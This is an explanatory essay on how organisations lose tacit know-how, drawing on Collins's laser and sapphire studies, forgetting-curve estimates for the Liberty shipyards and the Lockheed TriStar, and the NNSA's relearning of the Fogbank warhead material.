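# How organisations forget how to make things, and whether strategic judgement can be lost the same way

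## Tacit knowledge and how organisations lose it

Organisations sometimes lose the ability to make things they once made routinely. A firm or government agency can have the drawings, the money and a finished example, and still fail to produce another. The best-known case is Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads that the United States had to relearn how to make. Similar trouble has followed long pauses in building missiles, submarines and reactors. The usual explanation is that much of the skill was held by people and never written down, although money, management, missing parts and new rules often contribute. It is less settled whether strategic judgement can be lost the same way. People might lose the ability to choose sensible aims and plans if nobody around them has carried out a plan for a generation, as in armed forces long at peace, or if machines carry out the plans.

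### What people know and cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and who can keep cycling even with an entirely wrong theory of it. A teacher's words leave a gap that the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to tell. Polanyi thought the same of medical diagnosis, where a list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not practised at the bedside. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, brings together remarks in which Polanyi held that even making cloth or steel involves "unspecifiable know-how" on which the quality of the product depends.

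Later writers use the term more loosely. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, the sociologists known for claiming that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody could. The difference matters to a factory manager, because a few weeks of interviews and filming may be enough to capture knowledge that people could express but haven't. Polanyi cared mainly about knowledge that nobody could express. He also had a political reason to, as Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*: if the knowledge of working scientists was too personal for any state to possess, then the state had no business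 planning science. That may have inclined him to define inexpressible knowledge rather broadly.

### Lasers and sapphires

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge moves in practice in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later conducted interviews at the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

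Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. Successful builders learned through visits, telephone calls and moves of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody worked for a time at the source laboratory. Many first attempts after a visit still failed, and one group built what they took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Builders twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made a laser, and failed both times. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had first used it to build a laser. Dennis reports much the same of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, yet when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought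 in a Berkeley graduate to make sure of success.

In a Physics Today interview (*Q&A*, 2021), Collins explained one of the laser failures. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how far apart they should be. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This required a long lead, whose inductance (its opposition to a sudden change of current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the electrode, so their lead was short whether or not they knew why that mattered.

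The opposite mistake also occurred. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had meanwhile filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Experts can therefore overlook something essential in their own process or insist on something inessential, and a team that restarts production from an old specification inherits both errors.

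Some of the scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done the work but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The laser was therefore hard to copy partly because of rivalry, not only because of the nature of skill, and Collins did not rule out that somebody might one day build it from publications alone.

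His later case is cleaner in this respect, because the people who had the skill were trying to pass it on. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly it stops ringing after it is struck, and physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody in the West got past about 50 million until 1999, and some there doubted the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist returned to Glasgow the next summer, and after another week of long days in the laboratory the group measured a Q of more than 100 million.

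The Glasgow team had been hanging their crystal on steel piano wire. The visitor used fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, a method that worked only for people with the right kind of skin. He also spent days making tiny adjustments to the set-up before he believed a reading, whereas his hosts would have accepted one after a morning. The Russians had published the advice to use a fatty film such as pork fat, but words can't convey the right amount of fat or how much patience is enough.

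From this work Collins drew up five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact. The laser cases fit the scheme as well.

| Kind | Why writing does not carry it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds the trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions and volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so the one does not think to tell and the other does not think to ask | Glasgow pumped out the chamber for two and a half hours before each run; the Moscow physicist took about half that for trial runs |
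| Ostensive | Only pointing, showing or feeling conveys it | The right amount of grease on a thread |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it is important | The short capacitor lead, where builders simply copied a working machine |
| Uncognised | People can do it and have no idea how | Speaking one's native language in well-formed sentences |

The most important distinction for an organisation about to stop making something is between what its experts know but have not written down and what nobody knew the process depended on. A manager who acts in time can save much of the first kind of knowledge by interviewing the experts, filming them, or keeping two or three of them on to train pupils. Interviews cannot capture the second kind, because the experts do not know that there is anything to tell. Apprenticeship sometimes can, because a learner who copies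 everything also copies the important thing. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi's remark that apprentices pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000), the working-paper version of the sapphire study, gives the example of Stradivarius, who passed his varnish on to his apprentices, though its importance had only just come to light when Collins wrote.

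A process may also depend on a property of a bought-in material or a quirk of one machine, rather than on a human habit. The term "unrecognised condition" covers anything, habits included, that a process depended on without its makers knowing it. Such a condition goes unnoticed until something changes and the product fails. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges but still lost a significant number of them. They eventually traced the losses to how technicians handled the parts, a detail that must have seemed too trivial to pass on.

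### The routes of loss

Organisations lose tacit knowledge when people leave. Retirement is the slowest way this happens. Lay-offs at the end of a production run can empty a workshop in a month, and the best staff often find other work first. Organisations also lose more knowledge than one might expect when they scrap equipment, because skill tends to be built into it. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. The skill is easy to spread while the machine exists, but if the machine is scrapped after the skilled technicians have gone, both forms of the skill are lost.

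Records are usually less complete than their volume suggests, because their writers left out what everyone in the building already knew. Secrecy makes this worse by limiting the number of copies and readers. *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?* (2010) lists secrecy among the causes of lost technology, along with war, catastrophe and benign neglect, in which people forget without deciding to because nobody makes the effort to remember.

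Suppliers close or change their products, taking with them know-how that the buyer never had. Regulators tighten the rules on safety or pollution, so a method that experienced staff remember perfectly is no longer legal. A new batch of an input, or a substitute for it, meets the written specification but differs in some way that nobody thought to specify. Even an organisation that had forgotten nothing would have to deal with these changes. But to judge whether a substitute will do, somebody has to know what mattered about the original. Once the experienced staff have left, adapting to a changed supplier can require a research project rather than ordinary engineering.

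### Why a generation matters

Once an organisation stops doing a job, retirement alone steadily removes the people who have done it. If careers last 30 years, ages are evenly spread, and everyone on the staff has done the job when it stops, then one-thirtieth of the staff retire each year and their replacements never get to do it. After *t* years the share with first-hand experience is 1 − *t*/30, which is half after 15 years and zero after 30.

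The share overstates how much experience remains, because the people still in the workforce were the juniors when the work stopped. The total years of hands-on practice in the workforce shrinks as the square of the share, (1 − *t*/30)².

| Years since the work stopped | Staff with first-hand experience | Hands-on years remaining, against the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 67% | 44% |
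| 15 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% |
| 25 | 17% | 3% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

If the job takes ten years to master, the last person to have mastered it retires after 20 years, and for the final ten the only veterans are people who never finished learning it. Real workforces are less evenly spread in age. An organisation that hired in one burst will see that cohort retire at nearly the same time, and skill also fades in people who stay but no longer practise. But retired staff can often still be consulted by telephone, and related work keeps some of the skill alive.

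Polanyi also put the limit at a generation, but more absolutely, writing that an art that falls into disuse "for the period of a generation is altogether lost". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage along with his example of the Stradivarius violin. "Altogether" seems too strong, because people can reinvent a skill. Collins notes that an Australian group reported repeating the sapphire result independently, using tungsten wire. Dennis studied states trying to build nuclear weapons and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme, but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. After a generation, an organisation can no longer ask somebody who has done the work, so it has to rediscover how to do it.

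### How to read the famous cases

Well-known failures are a biased sample. Auditors and journalists don't investigate restarts that go smoothly, and hardly anyone writes papers about them, so the published record is poor evidence of how often lapsed production resumes without trouble. Collins acknowledged this problem in his own work: the laser was probably "untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis, since the field was new and the skill was visible in hardware. The explanations given for failures can also be biased. Managers can find it easier to blame lost knowledge than to admit that a project was badly run or short of money, and specialists who want to protect their budgets have reason to agree. Cases chosen in this way can show how loss happens and what its consequences are, but not how often it happens.

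In each of these cases, how people solved the problem is often the best evidence of what was missing. If a call to a retired technician solved it, the knowledge existed but nobody had written it down. If the veterans were as baffled as the newcomers and only experiments found the cause, the process had depended on a condition nobody had recognised. If the trouble ended when money or a new supplier arrived, forgetting was probably never the main problem.

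## Measured forgetting in shipyards and an aircraft factory

Factories that build the same large product many times log the labour spent on every unit, whether or not anything goes wrong, so their records give a less selective picture of lost skill than the famous failures do. Researchers have used these logs to estimate organisational forgetting, the loss of an organisation's productive skill over time, measured by the extra labour or time each unit takes. Their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of accumulated experience lost every month.

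### The learning curve and its forgetting version

The method starts from a pattern that T. P. Wright reported in 1936. As Benkard (2000) recounts in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, Wright noticed that the labour needed for each aircraft fell as the number already built went up. The usual formula for this learning curve is

L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labour for one unit, A is the labour for the first unit, E is accumulated experience and b sets how steeply labour falls. In the simplest version E is just a count of the units built. Every doubling of E multiplies labour by 2^(−b), so the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales, the form in which scholars have usually fitted it to factories, according to Lapré, in *Inside the Learning Curve*. Wright's figures led engineers to adopt a "20% learning curve", in which each doubling cuts labour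 by 20% and b is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

Experience never wears out in this version. An aircraft finished ten years ago counts for as much as one finished last month, even if everyone who worked on it has left. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the formula so that experience decays:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + output(t−1)

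Here t counts months, and δ is the share of its experience that the organisation keeps each month. If δ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. If δ is 0.96, the organisation loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month and adds the previous month's output.

Under the ordinary curve, labour per unit keeps falling for as long as production lasts. With forgetting, a factory that builds *q* units a month gains experience only until the monthly loss equals the monthly output, which happens when E reaches *q*/(1 − δ). That is 25 months' worth of output if δ is 0.96, and four months' worth if δ is 0.75. The rate of production therefore matters as well as the total. A factory working twice as fast ends up with twice the usable experience, and a slowdown makes each unit more expensive even if production never stops.

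Forgetting is also hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out that figures from a steady military contract might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting and a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting equally well. A researcher needs data from a producer whose output rose and fell sharply to tell the two apart.

### Two estimates for the Liberty ships

The American shipyards of the Second World War seemed a good place to test the new formula. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began a huge expansion of the merchant fleet, built around a standard welded cargo vessel called the Liberty ship. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, by far the largest production run of a single class of ship, and that labour productivity rose by about 40% a year. Because many yards built the same design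 at different speeds, the effects of differences in experience ought to show up clearly in the labour figures.

Argote, Beckman and Epple fitted the forgetting formula to the yards' output and labour and concluded that experience decayed very quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, as putting their estimate at 15% to 25% a month, which corresponds to a δ between 0.75 and 0.85. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have kept between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

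Thompson later assembled new data on the same programme from primary sources in the National Archives. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) reports forgetting rates that are much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figures as 3% to 6% a month, or a δ of 0.94 to 0.97. He adds that a yard losing experience at this pace would lose half of it in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

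One reason for the gap is that Thompson could control for the mix of ships each yard was building. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* covers a period in 1944 when shipyard employment was falling and output was shifting from merchant to naval vessels. Such a shift can be mistaken for forgetting. Suppose a yard spends 5 million hours a month on ten Liberty ships, then moves 2 million of those hours to a new type of vessel and completes six Liberty ships with the rest. Its workers are as skilled as before, and each Liberty ship still takes 500,000 hours. But if a researcher divides all the yard's hours by its Liberty ships, labour per ship appears to rise by two-thirds just as output falls. The formula can fit that rise only if the yard is assumed to have forgotten a great deal.

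Changes in capital and quality can also distort estimates of learning and forgetting. Calship was one of the largest yards in the programme, and in his 1997 draft of the paper on learning, Thompson found that its gains in output per worker were strongly associated with more capital per worker and with lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Some of what earlier researchers took for learning was therefore better equipment and hastier work. An error in measuring learning also affects the estimate of forgetting, because the two are estimated together. If a yard installs new cranes, its recent output will predict its productivity better than its older output does, and the fitted δ will fall even if nobody has forgotten anything.

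Thompson's estimate deserves more weight because it uses better records and accounts for more of the changes in the yards. The 0.75 figure is still useful as an extreme case, but it is poor evidence that shipbuilders lost a quarter of their skill every month.

### The TriStar's rising labour bill

Benkard's study avoids some of these problems because Lockheed supplied labour figures for individual aircraft. The company built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, and the figures were complete for all but the last 12. Yearly output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft because the market was turbulent and the TriStar competed closely with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10.

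At first, the labour needed to build each TriStar fell as expected. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one-sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then started to rise. Air travel went into recession and Lockheed cut output, and when production picked up again at the end of the decade, each aircraft took more labour than before. The hours reached a second peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

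An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well, with a learning rate of 30%, but fits the whole run badly. When Benkard allowed experience to decay, the unexplained variation fell by about four-fifths. He estimated δ at 0.952, or 0.960 once he also allowed for a new version of the aircraft. At 0.960, Lockheed would keep 61% of its experience over a year without production.

The new version, the L-1011-500, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a rearranged cargo hold. Lockheed built it in the same plants from 1978, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other. On his figures, the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than a standard TriStar would have at that point. Production skill can evidently be very specific, which matters for any restart that also updates the design.

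Benkard considered several other explanations for the rising hours. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll through the slump, labour per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output had recovered. A strike in the last three months of 1977 came when the line was already slow, and the hours were still high more than two years later. Building two versions at once doesn't account for the pattern either, because the -500 became steadily less efficient to build for about two years after its introduction, although the number of versions hadn't changed.

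The economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) dispute this account in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, arguing that simpler explanations do at least as well. Two of them had worked on production costs in the 1980s at McDonnell Douglas, which had a comparable assembly line. Clement (2011) describes their evidence in *Is forgetting a problem?*. They first looked at costs around strikes, for the TriStar and for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, and found that costs rose a little and soon returned to normal. They then built a model of MD-80 production that included strikes, parts shortages and aircraft grounded for maintenance, since airlines sometimes demanded that the factory take parts from unfinished aircraft to repair those in service. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any forgetting. When they applied it to the TriStar, forgetting played a much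 smaller role.

The evidence from strikes is weak because a strike is short, the same workers come back, and supervisors stay in practice by working on the line. None of this holds after mass lay-offs. The objection about parts is more serious. When a manufacturer raises output quickly, its suppliers may fall behind while its new workers are still learning the job, and either problem would raise the hours per aircraft. Kleiner and colleagues had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so we cannot tell from the TriStar figures how much each contributed. Benkard's 4% a month is probably best read as a high estimate of what Lockheed forgot.

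### Staff turnover and disuse

A factory can lose skill because experienced workers leave or because those who stay get out of practice. The TriStar data cannot separate these two causes, but Benkard gives a good reason to suspect turnover. Under Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union, senior workers could claim better jobs that fell vacant and displace junior colleagues during lay-offs. Filling one vacancy might move as many as ten people into new positions. Much of the existing workforce could therefore be new to its tasks.

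To separate the two causes, a researcher needs to follow individuals. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) does this with ambulance crews in Mississippi, using every trauma-related ambulance run in the state from 1991 to 2005. Each run can be traced to particular paramedics, whose histories show how much practice they have had and how recently. David and Brachet could therefore compare the skill a paramedic lost during inactivity with what the company lost when a newcomer replaced an experienced paramedic. Both reduced performance, and turnover had twice the effect of individual skill decay.

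Using only company totals means assuming that a departed worker's experience is worth as much to the company as a current employee's. This is wrong for most skilled work, and it makes δ in the shipyard and aircraft studies a combination of knowledge lost when workers leave and forgetting among those who stay. Better pay or conditions may keep people from leaving, while refresher training and regular practice help the remaining workers retain their skills. Benkard suggests that a manufacturer might even gain by keeping underused workers through a slump.

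The two-to-one ratio may not hold for a shipyard or a missile plant. Ambulance companies have unusually high turnover, and David and Brachet describe the evidence on turnover from other industries as mixed. The kind of skill also matters. Earlier research they cite found that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Labour hours measure slowness better than mistakes, but forgetting can also affect quality. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the resulting quality gains.

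### From a one-year stop to a twenty-year gap

Under this formula, an organisation that stops production completely for *n* months keeps δ^n of its experience, so its labour per unit rises to δ^(−bn) times what it was before. With a 20% learning rate (b = 0.32), a 12-month stop and a δ of 0.96, the organisation keeps 61% of its experience (0.96^12), and the first unit after the restart takes about 17% more labour (0.61^(−0.32) ≈ 1.17). If δ is 0.75, only 3% of the experience is left and labour roughly triples.

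| δ | Experience left after 12 months | Labour per unit after 12 months | Labour per unit after 20 years, if the formula still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.97 | 69% | up 12% | 10 times |
| 0.96 | 61% | up 17% | 23 times |
| 0.94 | 48% | up 27% | about 116 times |
| 0.75 | 3% | 3 times | about 4 billion times |

The 17% is somewhat too low for Lockheed itself. Benkard estimated learning and forgetting together, and found a steeper learning curve (b = 0.63) alongside his δ of 0.96. With both of his estimates, a 12-month stop raises labour by 36%.

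Fast forgetting also implies fast recovery. If a factory had reached its steady level before the stop and resumes at its old rate, with b at 0.32 and δ at 0.96, labour is still about 9% above the old level after a year of renewed production. With δ at 0.75 it is within about 1%, because a factory that forgets so quickly only ever used its last few months of experience. The formula assumes that an organisation can relearn by building more units, exactly as it learned the first time.

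The last column of the table extends the formula to a production gap of 20 years. Even the moderate δ of 0.96 gives 23 times the labour, and with Benkard's steeper curve it is about 480 times. But a workforce that had forgotten everything should do no worse than beginners, and Lockheed's first TriStar, built by people who had never made one, took only about six times the labour of the best one. The formula goes wrong because it allows experience to fall far below the equivalent of a single unit, so predicted labour rises without limit above that of the first unit.

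Lockheed never closed the TriStar line during the period Benkard studied, and the whole Liberty ship programme lasted about four years. Both estimates come from producers that sped up, slowed down and moved people around. A constant monthly loss may be a fair approximation over a year or two of such changes, but the data give no reason to expect the same percentage to disappear every month for decades.

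The loss should be steep at first and then flatten until the last veterans retire. At a δ of 0.96, half the experience is gone in 17 months, whereas retirement alone would take 15 years to halve the share of staff who had done the job, on the even-age calculation given earlier. The fast loss in the factories must therefore come mainly from lay-offs, job changes and lack of practice. Once the lay-offs are over, the remaining veterans leave much more slowly. Drawings, tools and test records also decay slowly if somebody looks after them.

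Benkard mentions a case that does not fit well with the idea of steady decay. Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft to another site. The move in the middle of a production run had a "disastrous" effect, while the move between two runs had very little. The comparison involves only two moves, and Lockheed may have had more time to prepare for the second run, but it suggests that how a company manages a break can matter as much as the break itself.

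Other omissions make the formula too optimistic about a long gap. It assumes that the restarted product is the same as the old one, which is unlikely after 20 years because rules and suppliers change. If about 30% of the experience failed to carry over between two versions of the TriStar built side by side, the share lost between designs a generation apart could be considerably larger.

The formula also cannot represent a skill that is lost outright. It predicts that a unit can be finished in a finite number of hours, no matter how little experience remains. This is reasonable for riveting a fuselage, which a novice can do slowly. It is unreasonable when a process depended on an unrecognised condition that has since changed, because every unit may then fail its tests, however many hours workers spend on it.

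## Fogbank, the warhead material that had to be relearned

In March 2007 the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had a new factory, trained operators and a process reconstructed from old records, but it still could not make usable Fogbank. More practice would not have helped, because the reconstructed process lacked something the original makers had supplied without knowing it.

Fogbank is a code name, and the material's composition and manufacture are secret, but officials have published a fair amount about how the ability to make it lapsed and was recovered. The fullest account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. A House subcommittee had asked how well the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains and produces US warheads, was managing its refurbishment work,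 so the auditors focused on schedules and budgets and wrote little about the material itself. The technical explanation comes from an article that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory published the same year.

### The line closes

Y-12 made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried by the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* dates production from 1975 to 1989. In the early 1990s the government decided to make no more and to dismantle the factory, according to a 2009 NNSA question-and-answer document reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Nobody then expected to need more of the material. Only a small pilot plant, which had made test quantities, survived.

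After the Cold War, the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 and no longer replaced old warheads with new designs. In 1996 the Department of Energy began a life extension programme to refurbish existing warheads so they could serve for another 20 to 30 years. The W76 joined the programme in 2000, and its refurbished version needed new Fogbank.

GAO found that by then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and that the agency had kept few records of the process. Retirement alone would have caused a much slower loss. On the even-age calculation given earlier, about 63% of the staff should still have had first-hand experience 11 years after the last batch. Closing the factory had presumably scattered the rest, much as lay-offs do in the shipyard and aircraft studies. The material was also hard to make, and there was no longer a factory to make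 it in.

### A sensible plan

At the start of the W76 programme, NNSA ranked Fogbank among its highest risks and drew up a plan to manage it. It would build a new factory early enough to relearn the process before full production, and engineers would practise in the pilot plant during construction. NNSA would also look into an alternative material that was easier to make, in case Fogbank proved too difficult.

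NNSA's first warhead refurbishment, of the W87, had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. GAO traced part of the delay to restarting a production complex that had deteriorated. NNSA's own report on the lessons of the W87 recommended demonstrating processes "early and often". It also warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", a belief that often proves false when money and people are short. GAO quoted that line from NNSA, but the Washington Examiner wrongly presents it as GAO's own comment on Fogbank. NNSA's later trouble with Fogbank is harder to excuse because the agency had already written the warning.

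### How each precaution slipped

NNSA judged that two years of trial runs would be enough to relearn the process. It wanted the first refurbished warhead in September 2007, so it chose March 2005 as the opening date for the factory and worked backwards from there to schedule design and construction. The schedule had no slack, so any construction delay would shorten the time for relearning.

Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the operators and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied. Late in the process, NNSA told the contractor to follow the stricter requirements for nuclear facilities, such as installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

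The manager of the W76 programme depended on the factory opening on time but had no authority over its construction, which Y-12 ran under a separate site office. When the March 2005 deadline passed, the manager took the matter to headquarters, which did not resolve it. The factory started work about a year late, so the engineers had one year to relearn the process instead of two.

The pilot plant might have made up some of the lost time. NNSA ran it from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because it had moved money from the W76 programme to work that it considered more urgent, including the W87 and the B61 bomb. It found more money in 2004, when it saw that the factory might be late. Engineers learned from the pilot work that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process, but they did less of this work than they had planned. A pilot plant is easy to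 cut because for years it produces only knowledge that nobody needs yet. In its reply to the auditors, NNSA conceded that its funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk plan for one of its weapon systems.

NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but soon dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. This is very close to the assumption that its own W87 report called unsafe. Its better reasons were that computer models at Los Alamos were not yet good enough to show that another material would behave in exactly the same way, and that the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests. No new material could acquire such a record after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

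GAO argues that if NNSA had steadily researched a substitute, it would at least have known more about whether one would work. That seems right, but the same report's account of the B61 bomb shows that a substitute can also fail. NNSA tried to replace another material it no longer made, which added $11 million to the programme's cost, and could not make the replacement to the required standard. It stayed on schedule only because the military relaxed a requirement, the government cut the number of bombs, and NNSA could reuse enough of the old material from dismantled bombs.

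### The failed batches and the bill

In March 2007, six months before it was due to produce the first refurbished warhead, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories as well as the factories. It also went back to the substitute it had dropped in 2000, and the models had improved since then. NNSA still had to delay the first warhead by a year, from September 2007. It later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008.

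The dates line up closely:

| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New factory starts work | March 2005 | About a year later |
| Two years of relearning end | About March 2007 | Successful production from spring 2008 |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Put back to April 2009, then missed again |

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, ready to start. Retellings sometimes inflate the total. The Washington Examiner treats the $69 million as a further sum spent after the $23 million, which counts the substitute twice and would bring the total to $92 million.

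The $69 million is a little over 2% of the roughly $2.9 billion that NNSA then estimated the programme would cost. It is also much smaller than the changes in NNSA's estimates, which went from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then to $2.7 billion in three successive years as the agency changed the number of warheads and its accounting rules. The year's delay mattered more because the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads. NNSA planned to catch up by refurbishing more of them each year, which left less room for further problems.

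NNSA spent $24 million to keep the Pantex plant on standby through fiscal year 2008, when it had nothing to assemble. The money paid in part for keeping up the assembly technicians' skills. NNSA had learned, at least for assembly, that if it disbanded a team, it might not be able to put the same team back together. That one year of standby cost slightly more than solving the Fogbank problem itself.

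The figures do not clearly show that the government should have paid to keep the Fogbank line going in the same way. At the Pantex rate, standby from 1989 to 2000 would have cost more than $260 million, several times the whole overrun. The comparison is loose, because a single production line would surely have been cheaper to maintain than an assembly plant, and the overrun excludes what NNSA had always meant to spend on a new factory. Even so, closing a line that nobody expected to need again was defensible. Keeping so few records is harder to defend, since better ones would have cost very little.

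### The impurity

Los Alamos explained the bad batches in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can* describes that article. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records and carried it out in a factory that met modern health and safety requirements. The new Fogbank did not work as it should because it was purer than the old material.

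One of the inputs had always contained an impurity, and the old purification step left some of it behind. The residue slightly altered the structure of the material, and a later production step depended on that alteration. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, so the later step no longer gave a good product, although every stage before it had gone as well as or better than in the 1980s. Nobody had ever set a level for the impurity, tested for it or tried to control it. The investigators traced the problem and worked out how much of the impurity the product needed. The factory now adds it deliberately and monitors the amount.

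The impurity's role is a clear example of the tacit knowledge that Collins called unrecognised. It also limits what any effort to preserve the skill could have achieved. If a manager had interviewed every operator in 1989, none would have had a reason to mention the impurity, and a film would have shown them purifying the material as thoroughly as they could. A new team that studied the interviews and the film, then bought cleaner inputs or better equipment, would have run into the same trouble.

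Veterans might still have shortened the search. The original scientists had noted production failures similar to those of the 2000s, which would fit unmonitored changes in the level of an impurity. Someone who remembered those failures could have told the newcomers that good operators sometimes got bad batches too, and that they should check the materials before blaming their technique. Stored samples of the old inputs would probably have been more useful, because a chemist could have compared them with the new ones. But a factory that is closing is unlikely to keep samples of a material it considers ordinary.

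The production gap also made the cause harder to find. If Y-12 had been making Fogbank continuously and had switched to a cleaner input, the product would have failed soon afterwards and the engineers would have known what had changed. When production restarted, the building, staff, equipment and purification were all new. Any of them could have been at fault, and the staff's inexperience was the most obvious possible cause.

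Los Alamos now works hard to preserve its knowledge. The laboratory's spring 2026 magazine describes Terrier, an AI tool that lets staff with the right clearance question more than two million classified documents (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The programme's manager calculated that cataloguing the laboratory's eight decades of records by hand would take about 2,000 years. A tool like this could have helped the Fogbank team find an old note about failed batches, if anybody had filed one, but not the level of impurity, which nobody had recorded. The same issue stresses mentoring and the "deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge", which can pass on more than documents do, though an apprentice would have reproduced the impurity only by continuing to use the old inputs.

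### Forgotten or mismanaged

Fogbank became famous for GAO's statement that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". In GAO's report, that loss helps explain why Fogbank looked risky in 2000. GAO's judgement of the next eight years is mostly about management. NNSA recognised the risk and wrote a plan to deal with it, but failed to carry the plan out. GAO notes that the one-year delay in starting the factory "corresponded almost exactly" to the one-year delay of the whole programme.

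The dates support them. The factory started work in about spring 2006 and was producing successfully by spring 2008, so relearning took about two years, as NNSA had estimated. If the factory had opened on time and the engineers had worked at the same pace, they would have had good Fogbank by about spring 2007, soon enough for the first warhead. This argument is rough, because Code Blue brought in people and money that the team might not have had without a crisis, and the search might have taken longer without them. Still, it suggests that NNSA had understood the size of the task quite well, but lost half the time it had set aside because the factory opened late.

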